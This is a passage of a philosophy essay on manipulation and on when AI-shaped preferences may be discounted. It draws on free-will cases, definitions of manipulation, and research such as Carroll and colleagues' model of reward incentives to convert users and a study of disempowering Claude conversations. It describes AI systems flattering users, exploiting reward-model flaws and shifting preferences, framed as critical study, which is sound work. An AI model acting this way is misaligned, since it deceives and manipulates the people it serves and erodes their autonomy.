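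De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* describes cases that cause trouble for the main soft-line replies. Some replies say that Plum is not responsible because of how his action is related to the manipulator. But if an electromagnetic storm left Natalie, a gentle woman, with a killer's values, and she killed her neighbour, many people would excuse her as readily as if psychologists had changed her, although there is no manipulator. Other replies, including Mele's, object that manipulators bypass a person's capacities. But if a goddess created a fertilised egg, knowing that it would grow into a man who does a particular thing thirty years later, she would finish her work before he had any capacities to bypass.

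McKenna prefers the hard line where possible, and he reverses Pereboom's argument. Someone with an open mind about determinism has no decisive reason to deny that the ordinary Plum is responsible. If no two neighbouring cases differ relevantly, she should also keep an open mind about the Plum whose brain the neuroscientists control. In *Resisting the manipulation argument* (2014), McKenna accepts that his reply requires resisting an attractive intuition. To make this easier, he points out that some new parents and religious converts report changing radically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled, and we still hold them responsible.

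The philosopher Stephen Kearns poses a dilemma for manipulation arguments in general, and Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, aims a similar one at Pereboom's case of the button. Kearns reasons that if the manipulation itself removes a victim's responsibility, then manipulated people differ from ordinary people. If it does not, a story without manipulation should also persuade us that someone is not responsible, but his own stories about people whose actions are determined and whom nobody manipulates fail to do so. De Marco and Cyr describe a version in which Plum has a small chance of falling unconscious instead of deciding to kill. His decision is then not determined, yet he still seems not to be responsible. Most people therefore seem to be reacting to what happened to Plum's mind and not to determinism.

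### From blame to preferences

Fischer thinks that our reactions to manipulated people respond to their loss of autonomy, and that people can be responsible without being autonomous. If he is right, stories about manipulation are better evidence about whether a person's preferences are their own than about whether they deserve blame.

Given this debate, anyone who wants to discount a manipulated preference has to explain how it differs from one that came from a strict upbringing. And if Natalie's new values are not her own, a preference can lose authority even when nobody has done anything wrong.

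Pereboom's conclusion about blame does not carry over to preferences. If nobody deserved blame, people could in principle stop blaming one another, but they would still have to count preferences to make shared decisions, such as a town's decision about its buses. And if every preference had the same defect, that defect would be no reason to count one person's preference for less than another's.

Whether someone is to blame for acting on a preference is also a separate question from whether the preference is good evidence of his welfare or should count as a vote. Manipulation can make a preference suspect as a vote even when it is good evidence of welfare. Suppose the neuroscientists press their button just before Plum chooses a pension. He now thinks harder about his own interests, so his choice may be better evidence of what is good for him than the one he would otherwise have made. If they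 instead press it before an election to get him to vote for lower taxes, his new preference may still be good evidence of what would benefit him, but they have in effect cast his vote.

### Four definitions of manipulation

Pereboom's imagined neuroscientists would need to perform brain surgery or a similar intervention to manipulate someone, but most real manipulators use words and pictures. Philosophers disagree about what makes such influence manipulative.

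On one popular view, manipulation is hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. They count an influence as hidden if she is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what affected her decision. Unlike Colburn, they do not require that knowing about the influence would stop it from explaining her preference. Their definition clearly distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and threats, which people usually notice.

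Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, collects examples of manipulation that is not hidden. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear. She can see what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels. Zaire, an expert in online marketing, notices more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them, yet she begins to doubt her plan not to have children. A defender of the hidden-influence view could say that Janice was moved by a bad reason, or even coerced, but not manipulated. That is plausible for Janice, who can weigh her parents' worry against her holiday, but less so for Zaire, because nobody has threatened her and the advertisements give her no new reason to have a child.

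Klenk also worries that governments accepting this view might think it enough to teach people to recognise tricks, since people would no longer be manipulated once they saw through them. Teaching this is often easier politically than restraining the people who use the tricks.

Robert Noggle defines manipulation by the state of mind that the manipulator tries to produce. On his view, a person ideally has true beliefs, desires what she has reason to want, and feels emotions that suit the situation. To manipulate her is to try to move her away from these ideals as the manipulator understands them, for example by lying to her, tempting her or stirring up unjustified anger. Janice's father is not a manipulator on this definition, because he sincerely thinks that she ought to feel guilty. Anne Barnhill, the philosopher who invented the example, replaces the manipulator's own ideals with what is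 really in the target's interest. Both versions have difficulty with people who secretly push someone towards a better state of mind. If a heavy drinker's friends covertly fill his news feed with accurate articles about liver disease, his beliefs improve, but he may still feel manipulated when he finds out.

Klenk himself defines manipulation as careless influence. On his account, one person aims to manipulate another if and only if two conditions hold:

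- she aims, by some method, to get the other person to do, think or feel something; and
- she disregards whether that method reveals to him any reasons he may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A manipulator can therefore care deeply about whether the other person has such reasons. A father who gets his son to eat vegetables by pretending the fork is an aeroplane is manipulating him, even if he knows that vegetables are good for the boy. Klenk accepts this and suspects that manipulating young children is often permissible.

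Klenk quotes a 2016 definition by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, under which an influence is manipulative if it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" someone's ability to reflect and deliberate. The further it falls short, the more manipulative it is. The definition does not mention the influencer's intentions. Klenk objects that many harmless influences do not engage deliberation at all. One might add the example of a shout that makes a pedestrian jump out of the way of a car. The definition also does not specify how much engagement is sufficient, and one needs a theory of appropriate influence to decide that.

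### A teacher and an advertiser

A teacher who shows her pupils the evidence that smoking causes cancer, and lets them question it, is not manipulating them on any of these definitions. The definitions give different results for a teacher who gets six-year-olds to share their toys by handing out gold stars. She hides nothing and believes the children have good reason to share, so she is not manipulating them on the hidden-influence view or on Noggle's. On Klenk's definition, she is manipulating them if she does not care whether the stars help them see why sharing is good. On Sunstein's, whether she is manipulating them depends on how much reflection one can expect of a six-year-old.

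A weakness of Noggle's definition of manipulation is that it can exclude parents who frighten their daughter into lifelong belief with descriptions of hell. If they sincerely believe what they tell her and think terror is the right response to it, they are trying to bring her closer to what they see as the ideals for belief and emotion. By his definition, they are therefore not manipulating her, however little she can now question what they taught her.

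On Klenk's definition, an advertiser who puts a watch on a film star's wrist is a manipulator if he would have used whatever method sold the most watches. He is also manipulating people if he runs a plain advertisement with an accurate description and price only because it sells best. This may be a fair judgment of the advertiser, but it would be a mistake to doubt the preference of a customer who read the description, compared prices and decided to buy. Klenk says his account covers manipulative action and leaves open what it is to be manipulated, but anyone deciding whether to rely on a preference needs to know about the person who was influenced.

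One can apply Klenk's idea to the process instead of the influencer's attitude. The process then fails the test if it would have produced the preference just as easily had there been no good reason for it. An accurate price would not persuade a careful shopper to buy an overpriced watch, but a film star might. Weak evidence about smoking would not convince attentive pupils, whereas gold stars can reward almost any behaviour. Natalie's storm also fails, since it would have changed her whatever reasons she had.

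This test comes closer to what Dworkin wanted than a list does, because it gives a reason for treating lessons and hypnosis differently and can be applied to new techniques. It also distinguishes Carla's opposition to the bus line from Ana's, since Carla's depends on what the budget contained, while hopelessness would have led Ana to oppose the line however good the buses were. But it is less helpful for tastes. If someone comes to like a song after hearing it fifty times, the radio station hasn't shown her a reason to like it, yet nothing seems wrong with her liking it. Ben's enjoyment of cycling may be similar. Much early upbringing would also fail the test when it happens, so we must also ask whether the child could later examine what she learned. The test is most useful for preferences that people hold for reasons, such as most preferences about public policy.

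### When nobody meant it

Developers train some recommender systems to show people whatever they are most likely to click on. The company running such a system wants clicks. If it doesn't care whether its recommendations give users any reason to click, it meets Klenk's conditions for manipulating them into clicking. But users may also form new political opinions that the company never aimed to produce.

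Klenk's example is Marianne, a moderate Republican who uses Twitter. She believes its algorithm favours posts that stir up emotion, and she knows the more radical people she follows want to provoke her. Even so, she feels more resentment towards the media and the left after browsing. The radicals intended this, so Klenk's definition applies to them, and Noggle's does too if they think her resentment is unjustified. The company did not intend it. Klenk leaves open whether the algorithm could count as a manipulator. Sunstein's definition is easier to apply here because one can judge how far the feed engages Marianne's reflection without first deciding whether an algorithm has aims.

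Chatbots learn partly from people's approval. In the standard method, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes this method and notes that chatbots can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model, giving high-scoring answers that don't really satisfy anyone.

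People might approve of an answer because its arguments are good or because it agrees with them, and their choice alone does not show which. Training on approval therefore rewards accuracy if the raters check facts, or flattery if they like to hear that they are right. Dan's assistant called the bus line wasteful because such answers pleased its users, and would have done so even if the line had been excellent value. So his preference fails the adapted test, although he may have thought carefully about everything the assistant told him. This is also a problem for Sunstein's definition, because a one-sided selection of facts can engage someone's reflection as fully as a balanced one.

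Human intent matters most in deciding who has wronged whom. If a taxi company had paid for the assistant to criticize the bus line, Dan would have a complaint against the taxi company. If the slant arose from ratings, he might still accuse the developers of negligence, but not of plotting against him. Buckareff extends his argument to machines that carry out their designer's intentions, because the designer then acts by proxy. That argument could cover a device that the neuroscientists had built to press their button for them, but not a slant that nobody planned.

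Intent also matters because people with a goal, unlike natural forces such as storms, adjust their methods. A salesman whose first argument fails will try another. Recommender systems that keep learning from clicks also adjust. If a user stops responding to angry posts, the system may show her sentimental ones. It can therefore be as persistent as a human manipulator, even though nobody is trying to change her opinions. Because the system pursues clicks, her opinions may move in any direction that keeps her clicking.

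The influencer's intent makes little difference when a preference serves as evidence of what is good for someone. If the assistant never mentioned how many people used the bus, Dan would be equally ignorant whether a taxi company had paid for the omission or earlier users had found passenger numbers dull. Intent may matter more when the preference counts as a vote, because a taxi company that changed enough minds would gain a say in the result that it was not entitled to.

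### Personalisation, scale and a common source

None of these ways of influencing people is new. Newspapers choose stories that will sell copies, politicians repeat what gets applause, and some friends never disagree with anyone. If flattery from an assistant makes the resulting preference suspect, so does flattery from a friend. AI systems may still differ from these older influences in degree.

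One possible difference is how closely language models can fit their influence to each person. Gârbacea argues that models should learn what individual users prefer, because a model trained on averaged preferences is built for an average user who may not exist. Developers can give a model a record of a user's past conversations, or let it learn from how she edits its answers and how long she stays engaged. An expert and a beginner could then get different explanations of the same idea, as they would from a good tutor. Gârbacea lists filter bubbles, psychological manipulation and value lock-in among the risks, but thinks developers can manage them by keeping some safety limits the same for everyone. Personalisation can help a user understand the reasons for a view, or make her more likely to accept it without understanding them. Which it does depends on whether the model learns from signs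 that she has understood or only from signs that she is pleased.

Scale is another possible difference. A good salesman also adapts to his customers, but he can talk to only a few at a time. Gârbacea points out that ratings from a few thousand people shape models that serve billions.

Many people may also get their information from the same system. A teacher's bias affects her own class, and other teachers have different biases. Suppose three hundred of Dan's neighbours asked the same assistant about the bus line and all came to oppose it. If they had reached this view separately, from their own journeys and different friends and newspapers, their agreement would be some evidence that the line was wasteful. But if the assistant gave them all the same slanted account, their agreement adds little to what the town could have learned by asking the assistant once.

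A personalised assistant might have the opposite effect. It could tell drivers that the bus line was wasteful and bus users that it was essential, because that was what each group liked to hear. The residents would then disagree more firmly, and the town might mistake this for a long-standing division.

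## Can anyone tell that an AI system shaped a preference?

Suppose the town suspects that AI assistants have turned residents against the bus line. To find out, it would have to compare what residents want now with what they would have wanted without the assistants, which nobody can observe. Asking another AI system to estimate what residents want does not solve this, because that system may also change what they want.

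### Predictions that make themselves true

Suppose a music service predicts that a listener likes jazz. It plays her jazz, she grows fond of it, and she soon chooses it herself. Her choices now confirm the prediction, but if the service had predicted folk, she might have grown fond of folk, and her choices would have confirmed that prediction too. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a self-fulfilling feedback loop, in which a predictive model leads to decisions that confirm its own predictions. Loops can also be self-negating, as when an app predicts a traffic jam and drivers avoid the road. *Performative Prediction* (2023) conjectures that any significant attempt to predict social behaviour affects that behaviour to some degree.

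The accuracy of such a system is therefore weak evidence that it has discovered a preference that was already there. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) summarises work by Perdomo and colleagues (2020) showing that a predictor can be the best one for the behaviour it has caused, even if a different predictor would have led to fewer errors overall. If the music service retrains on the listener's recent choices, it will go on playing jazz. The paper also reports Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt's (2018) finding that training on data from people who have already seen recommendations makes their behaviour more alike without making them better off.

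Engineers could instead test a system on data from before its release, which it could not have influenced. For the same reason, those data cannot show how the system affects its users.

*Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) questions whether recommender systems have the right kind of information at all. It argues that researchers usually justify these systems by saying that they estimate users' preferences and so recommend what is good for them, but that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and relies on economic theories that later research has contradicted. Self-fulfilling recommendations make this gap more serious. The listener's love of jazz is good evidence of what she would enjoy tonight, but it is no evidence that jazz has served her better than folk would have.

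### When it pays to change someone

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of systems that can change the people they serve. AI researchers often describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The goal of training is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total score. The reward function usually stays fixed.

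In the new model, the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Those actions can change θ as well as the outside world, so the person can score the same action differently before and after θ changes.

The paper's main example concerns a man called Bob. At each step, the AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking them and scores the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further exposure at 100. If the system stops, he goes back to his original state.

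Suppose the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step. Constant exposure then earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later step, for a total of 100(H − 2) over H steps. If doing nothing earns 10 a step, as in a second example that Carroll and colleagues call mathematically identical, its total is 10H. Doing nothing therefore earns more over two steps (20 against 0), but exposure earns more over three (100 against 30), and the gap grows with each further step. Exposure would also earn more from three steps onwards if doing nothing earned zero.

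Converting people is the policy that produces the highest total, even though nobody asked for a system that does this. The researchers think that recommender systems trained by trial and error on clicks have roughly the same objective of maximizing that total, because each click reflects the user's state at the time.

They also prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states, where a person who enters the second can't return to the first. If the best possible long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to change the person.

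Shortening the planning period removes the incentive in Bob's case, but not in every case. Clickbait scores highly at first but reduces the user's trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the present step will serve it. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid clickbait.

The scores are invented, so the example shows that such incentives are possible, but not how common they are. The model also has no common scale for comparing the original Bob's scores with the converted Bob's. One might object that if becoming a conspiracy theorist were really so bad, the original Bob would have scored it much lower than −100. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and the original Bob could lower his again.

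### Which Bob should judge?

The trouble remains if each step is scored by Bob's final preferences instead of his current ones. Over three steps, exposure earns 100 when each step is scored by his preferences at that step, −300 when every step is scored by his initial preferences, and 300 when every step is scored by his final preferences. Scoring by final preferences favors exposure even when there is only one step, because the converted Bob approves of his own conversion.

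Judging by initial preferences gives the answer most people would want for Bob, and it is sometimes right in ordinary life. In another example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. If she later asks it to order fast food, the assistant has some reason to hold her to her original request. But if Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the same standard would favor keeping him one, and converting him back if he lost interest. The researchers call this reward lock-in.

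Following someone's initial preferences can also make them miserable. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, has always wanted to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. With encouragement from his assistant, he becomes one and hates it. An assistant that followed his initial preferences would still keep him writing.

The researchers compare eight objectives and find a case in which each gives a bad or uselessly cautious result.

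| Objective | How it judges what the system does | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each step | Converts Bob if there are at least three steps |
| Final reward | By the person's preferences at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | By the person's preferences at the start | Keeps Derek writing poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences the person would have had at each step without the system | Keeps Derek writing poetry |
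| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, while forbidding any effect on how they develop | Often leaves the system doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | By current preferences, looking only one step ahead | Serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that somebody has selected as correct | Depends on that selection, and keeps Derek writing if it favours his ambition |
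| ParetoUD | Allows only policies that every version of the person rates at least as highly as doing nothing | Leaves the system doing nothing for Bob |

Several of these objectives resemble philosophical accounts of which preferences count. Final reward works like an endorsement account that has no condition on how the person came to approve. Bob's conversion passes under final reward for the same reason that Beth's implanted values pass under Frankfurt's theory. Privileged reward covers idealised preferences, and the researchers give coherent extrapolated volition as an example.

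ParetoUD is the most interesting of the eight because it allows influence as long as no version of the person objects. A language tutor might pass if the student would welcome the lessons both before and after taking them. But people who change their minds about something important usually disagree with their former selves about it, and ParetoUD is no help in those cases.

The researchers conclude that there may be no definitive answer to what a system should do when preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic about AI assistants, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

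### The same numbers, a welcome change

Their second example makes it doubtful that a better formula would be enough. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. A nudge energises her, and she then scores nudges at 100, even for times when she will be tired again.

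Diana's case has the same structure, possible changes and scores as Bob's. Yet many people would approve of the trainer and object to the system that converts Bob. If they are right, no formula based only on the structure and the scores can give the correct answer in both cases. Others may think the trainer is paternalistic, but they too need something other than the scores to explain why.

Historical accounts and definitions of manipulation cover most of the facts missing from the numbers. It matters whether the trainer gave Diana reasons, whether she had agreed to nudges beforehand, and whether she can easily stop. For Bob, it matters whether the conspiracy theories are true. One could add these facts to the description of each case, so the result shows that somebody has to decide which facts to include, not that welcome and unwelcome influence are the same.

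The researchers expect this to be hard in practice. Methods for learning what people want tend to mix preferences with beliefs, biases and passing moods. If the scores change after a conversation, the person may have learned something, changed her values or become hungry.

### Influence compared with what?

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person's cognitive state develops under the system's actual policy with how it would develop under a policy of doing nothing, which they call the natural reward evolution. The system influences the person if the probabilities of the possible developments differ between the two policies.

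This definition is clear, but it requires deciding what counts as doing nothing. A personal trainer can stay silent, but a news feed has to show something. In the clickbait example, the researchers treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit this is somewhat arbitrary. If they compared the same system with a chronological feed, or with no feed at all, it could count as having a different amount of influence.

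Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, use a similar comparison to limit influence. They assume that AI systems will inevitably change what people want, and they propose five constraints on how this happens. They model a person's preferences in layers, from passing wants through practical goals to commitments and values, and track beliefs separately.

- Inner coherence limits how much conflict the system may create between the layers. An example of such conflict is someone who works longer hours to support a family and ends up neglecting it.
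- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied the person may be, looking back at the end, with the way things went.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast preferences may move from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences should not be expected to grow.
- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the system to keep the person's options open when it has little idea what she wants.

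Reflective endorsement is the weak point. Kanwal and Tran measure it from the person's final preferences, so the converted Bob passes, and a system could meet the requirement by changing the person until she approves. They mention that one could instead require endorsement over a longer period. This would help if the period included Bob before his conversion, but his views before and after conflict, and someone must decide between them.

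The other constraints might still protect Bob, because the conspiracy theories would increase his factual errors and his sudden conversion could exceed the limit on how fast preferences may change. A slow change based on true but selectively presented facts would be harder to catch. For example, Dan's assistant might have told him nothing false about the bus line.

Bounded influence can also miss changes that cancel out, because it compares averages. At each time t, it measures the distance d(E[θ] under the system, E[θ] under the baseline), where E[θ] is the person's expected preference state, and limits both the distance at each step and the total over time. If a system were equally likely to push someone towards the left or the right, her expected position might not move at all, even though the system would have moved her either way.

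Kanwal and Tran leave open the choice of baseline, distance measure and permitted amounts. They suggest that a human tutor may be a better baseline for an educational system than no tuition, and accept that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable where someone's existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination. They also note that nobody observes preferences or beliefs directly. The system has to infer both from its interactions with the person, and those same interactions may be changing them. An auditor who relied on the system's own estimates would have no independent check on them.

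### What conversations reveal

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic, or their actions do not fit their values. A value judgment is inauthentic if it does not reflect the person's own values, which the researchers define as deep principles that guide someone across many situations.

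They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She knows the facts and thinks that the forest matters. During a conversation, an assistant pressures her, without her realising it, into accepting that economic needs should override environmental protection. Her new judgment is inauthentic because it does not reflect what she values. It would be equally inauthentic if she cared most about jobs and the assistant had moved her towards conservation.

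Applying this definition requires knowing what the user valued before the conversation, which is seldom clear from a transcript. The researchers therefore measured potential for distortion. For value judgments, this means the user hands moral judgments over to the assistant, for example by repeatedly asking whether she is a good person or her partner is toxic. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard with so few levels.

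According to a summary by Anthropic, about 1 conversation in 2,100 had severe potential to distort value judgments, compared with 1 in 1,300 for beliefs and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild potential was much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1 per cent of those about software.

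These rates do not measure how many people's preferences changed. A woman who asks whether her partner is manipulative, and agrees when the assistant says yes, may already have thought so. She may also be deferring to the assistant in a way that fits her values, and Sharma and colleagues say that deference need not be disempowering. Dan might never have asked his assistant for a moral judgment. A rater could still count his conversation as a possible distortion of beliefs, because providing biased information is one of the criteria, but only if the rater knew enough about the bus line to recognise the bias.

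The researchers also looked for actual distortion, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted for them and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case in this sample in which a value judgment had actually become distorted.

That result is not very reassuring, because the method relies on signs within a single conversation, such as regret, and people may regret something years later or never. The method is least likely to detect a change that the person has fully accepted. Someone like Beth, who is delighted with her new values, would show no regret. People who do regret what an assistant led them to think have already begun to recover their old views.

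Users' approval does not help much either in detecting whether an AI system shaped a preference. The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. Approval was below average where users' values or actions seemed to have become distorted, partly because the researchers identified these cases by signs of regret. It was above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

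Training assistants directly on such ratings might reward this kind of influence. To test whether existing training does so, the researchers had Claude write 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering answers. They then used a standard preference model, which scores answers during training, to choose among up to 32 answers to each. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not reduce the share of disempowering ones, but it did not raise it substantially either.

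### Would the person notice?

Asking people whether an AI system influenced them is an unreliable test, because people often misjudge what caused their own views. In choice-blindness experiments, participants defended answers they had never given. People can also see an AI system's influence where there was none. For example, a man who has read an article about manipulative chatbots may blame his AI assistant for an opinion he picked up from his brother.

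According to Sharma and colleagues, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that when people wrote with the help of language models that favoured one opinion, the models shifted the opinions in the resulting texts. This does not show that the writers' preferences changed, because a hurried writer may accept a convenient sentence without believing it. If she later argues for the same view when writing alone, the view is more likely to have become hers.

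People may also notice an influence without being able to undo it. Suppose researchers randomly assigned people to write about a bus line, either alone or with an assistant that opposed it. They could then tell half of the assisted writers about the slant and ask everyone for their opinion a week later. If those who were told returned to roughly the same views as the people who wrote alone, while the other assisted writers stayed opposed, the assistant's effect depended on people not knowing about it. This would be evidence of covert influence in Colburn's sense.

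If learning about the slant made no difference, the result would be harder to interpret. People may have kept their new view because the assistant's arguments were good. Or they may have accepted that the assistant was biased but been unable to discount what it had told them, as a juror may remember evidence that a judge has told her to ignore. Giving everyone the best case for the bus line would help to separate these explanations, because people persuaded by a one-sided selection of facts should shift their view when they learn the missing ones.

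A warning may also make people overcorrect. Someone who hears that an assistant is biased may reject everything it said, including the true parts, and end up with a less well-founded opinion than before. So a preference that disappears after a warning was not necessarily produced by manipulation.

### From a group to one person

Randomised experiments are the best way to find out whether AI systems change what people want, because they provide a comparison that everyday life lacks. If chance alone decides who uses a system, the people who do not use it show roughly what the users would have wanted without it.

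Kanwal and Tran cite two such experiments on Facebook. In one, with 689,003 users, researchers changed which posts people saw and found shifts in the emotions they expressed. In the other, people stopped using Facebook before the 2018 American elections. They consumed less news, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Expressed emotion and polarisation are not quite preferences, but the same design would work for opinions about a bus line.

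Such an experiment measures an average effect on a group but cannot identify the people whose views changed. Suppose a town randomly gives 1,000 residents a slanted assistant and another 1,000 a balanced one. Afterwards, 600 people in the slanted group oppose the bus line, compared with 500 in the balanced group. Leaving chance variation aside, the slant has added 100 opponents.

If the slant never turned anyone in favour of the line, then 100 of the 600 opponents, or one in six, owe their opposition to it. The other 500 would have opposed the line anyway. But a slanted assistant can also annoy people into taking the other side. At the extreme, it could have turned 500 supporters into opponents and 400 opponents into supporters. The totals would be the same, but five in six of the opponents would owe their view to the slant. We cannot work out from the experiment alone where the true share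 lies between one in six and five in six, and even if we knew the exact share, we would not know whether Dan was among them.

A personalised assistant makes this problem worse. If it turned 200 drivers against the line and 200 bus users in favour of it, the number of opponents would not change, and researchers who looked only at the total would conclude that the assistant had no effect. To see the effect, they would have to compare drivers with drivers and bus users with bus users, which they could do only if they had thought to record who drove.

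Evidence about one person can make it more or less likely that an AI system shaped his preference. The assistant is a plausible cause if Dan praised the bus line in old messages and his current reasons first appeared in the assistant's answers, but a less plausible one if he had complained about wasteful bus lines for years. Even in the first case, he might have read the same reasons in a newspaper that week, and a complete record of his conversations with the assistant would not include what he heard at work.

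It is easier to find out whether Dan's preference still depends on the slant. Someone could show him the passenger numbers and costs that his assistant left out, and ask whether he still opposes the line. If he changes his mind, his earlier view was poorly informed, whether or not the assistant was the only cause. If he considers the new facts and keeps his view, he has better reasons for it than before, even if the assistant first gave him the idea.

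## May an institution discount AI-shaped preferences without paternalism?

If a town suspects that AI assistants have turned some residents against a bus line, ignoring those residents' answers would be paternalistic if done for their own good, but not if done to stop a taxi company from gaining a say in everyone else's buses. The town could still wrong those residents without being paternalistic, and they may not accept that benefiting their neighbours justifies ignoring their answers.

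### Goodin: laundering preferences

Goodin's *Laundering preferences* (2010, first published in 1986) defends keeping some preferences out of collective decisions. A theory that counts every preference gives weight to a sadist's wish to hurt people as well as to a starving person's wish to eat. Liberals usually respond by giving the possible victims rights, which block certain decisions however many people want them. Goodin calls this an output filter. He argues that we also need input filters, which leave certain preferences out of the count. Suppose most passengers want to bar a minority from the buses because they enjoy humiliating them. A right to travel would block the policy, but Goodin thinks officials would still have shown the minority disrespect if they had first counted that enjoyment in the policy's favour.

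As far as possible, Goodin wants to justify discounting a preference by appealing to other preferences the person already has. Her choices may misrepresent what she wants, perhaps because she lacked information. She may have agreed, at least implicitly, to give up her meddlesome preferences if other people give up theirs. She may have a second-order preference against the preference in question. Or her other preferences may imply one that she does not acknowledge, as with Gerald Dworkin's example of a driver who won't fasten his seat belt, although nearly everything else he plans to do depends on his health. Goodin's remaining ground is based on why we count preferences at all. Harsanyi thought that we do so out of human sympathy, which cannot oblige anyone to help a sadist.

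None of these grounds depends on how a preference arose, but two of them might apply to Dan. His assistant left out facts, and he probably would not want it to shape his opinions by telling him what users like to hear. If so, the town could claim to be following his own wishes when it sets his answer aside. But it could not infer from those wishes what his opinion would otherwise have been.

Goodin accepts that officials act paternalistically when they launder other people's preferences. He considers this paternalism gentle because it appeals to the person's own preferences and disregards a vote or a demand without forcing anyone to do anything. The absence of force is less reassuring in a consultation, where a resident has only an answer to contribute. In practice he proposes something much milder, that legislatures could forbid members to give racist reasons in debate but leave them free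 to vote as racist constituents wish. He concedes that this would be little more than a polite fiction, but he thinks people's dignity depends on such gestures.

In a companion chapter, he argues that officials can sometimes judge people's interests better than the people themselves, including when preferences have adapted. An official has no disappointment of his own to get over, and voters can remove him if he judges badly. This argument is plausible when officials set rules about seat belts. It is less plausible when a town has already cut a bus line, because its officials would like to believe that nobody misses it and may have consulted the same assistant as Dan.

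### Sunstein: overriding what people want now

In a 1991 article defending laws that override people's current preferences, Sunstein argued that a government cannot simply defer to existing preferences, because its own laws help to produce them. For example, people tend to value something more once the law has made it theirs. He described three situations in which a democracy may act against what people want as consumers. Citizens may have considered judgments that their consumer choices do not reflect, as when people who mostly watch soap operas vote to fund serious broadcasting. Their preferences may have adapted to injustice or a lack of opportunities. Or they may be addicted or short-sighted, so that satisfying each want as it comes leaves them worse off over time.

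The broadcasting case is the least paternalistic, at least toward the viewers who voted for the law, because they chose to override their own habits. But it offers little help with Dan. Sunstein appeals to people's judgments as citizens to correct their preferences as consumers, and the assistant has shaped Dan's judgments as a citizen, leaving no further vote to correct them.

The law's constant influence on preferences also does not mean that a state may shape them however it likes. Few people think that a government should try to change its citizens' sexual orientation, even if this would make nobody worse off.

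### The real self and the equal vote

Berlin gave the best-known warning against this kind of argument in a 1958 lecture. Once rulers distinguish a person's "real" self from the one who speaks and votes, they can ignore what she says, or coerce her, and claim to be giving her what she truly wants. Berlin allowed that it may sometimes be right to coerce people for a good they cannot see, but he objected to the claim that this is not coercion, since their real selves have agreed to it.

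On this view, the town may have grounds for not counting Dan's answer, but it should admit that it is overruling him rather than report that Dan, properly understood, supports the bus. The warning applies most directly to idealised preferences, which nobody expresses. It does not apply to forgery. If someone sent an answer in Dan's name without telling him, the town could delete it without a theory of his real self, because Dan would say that he never wrote it. But if he wrote the answer after talking to his assistant, he will say that it is his.

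Another objection is that citizens are entitled to an equal political voice, even if they are ill-informed. If the town discounts residents who relied on a slanted assistant but not those who relied on a slanted newspaper, it treats equally misinformed people unequally. Even if an assistant can mislead far more people in the same way at once, that is a reason to act against the assistant, not to value Dan's voice less than a newspaper reader's.

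The objection is weaker when the town is consulting residents to collect information and arguments, as officials often do, rather than taking a vote. If three hundred residents send the same argument about empty buses, the officials can check it once and give it the weight it deserves, whoever or whatever suggested it. They would treat a popular argument for the line in the same way. This takes away nobody's equal vote, because the consultation is not a vote, but the town would have to say so before people took part and avoid announcing afterwards that a majority had spoken.

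### Enoch: false consciousness for liberals

Marxists used "false consciousness" to describe, among other things, workers' acceptance of the system that exploits them. Liberals have distrusted the idea for Berlin's reasons. In his 2020 article, Enoch tries to give liberals a version they can accept. He argues that a preference can be non-autonomous if injustice plays the right kind of role in causing it.

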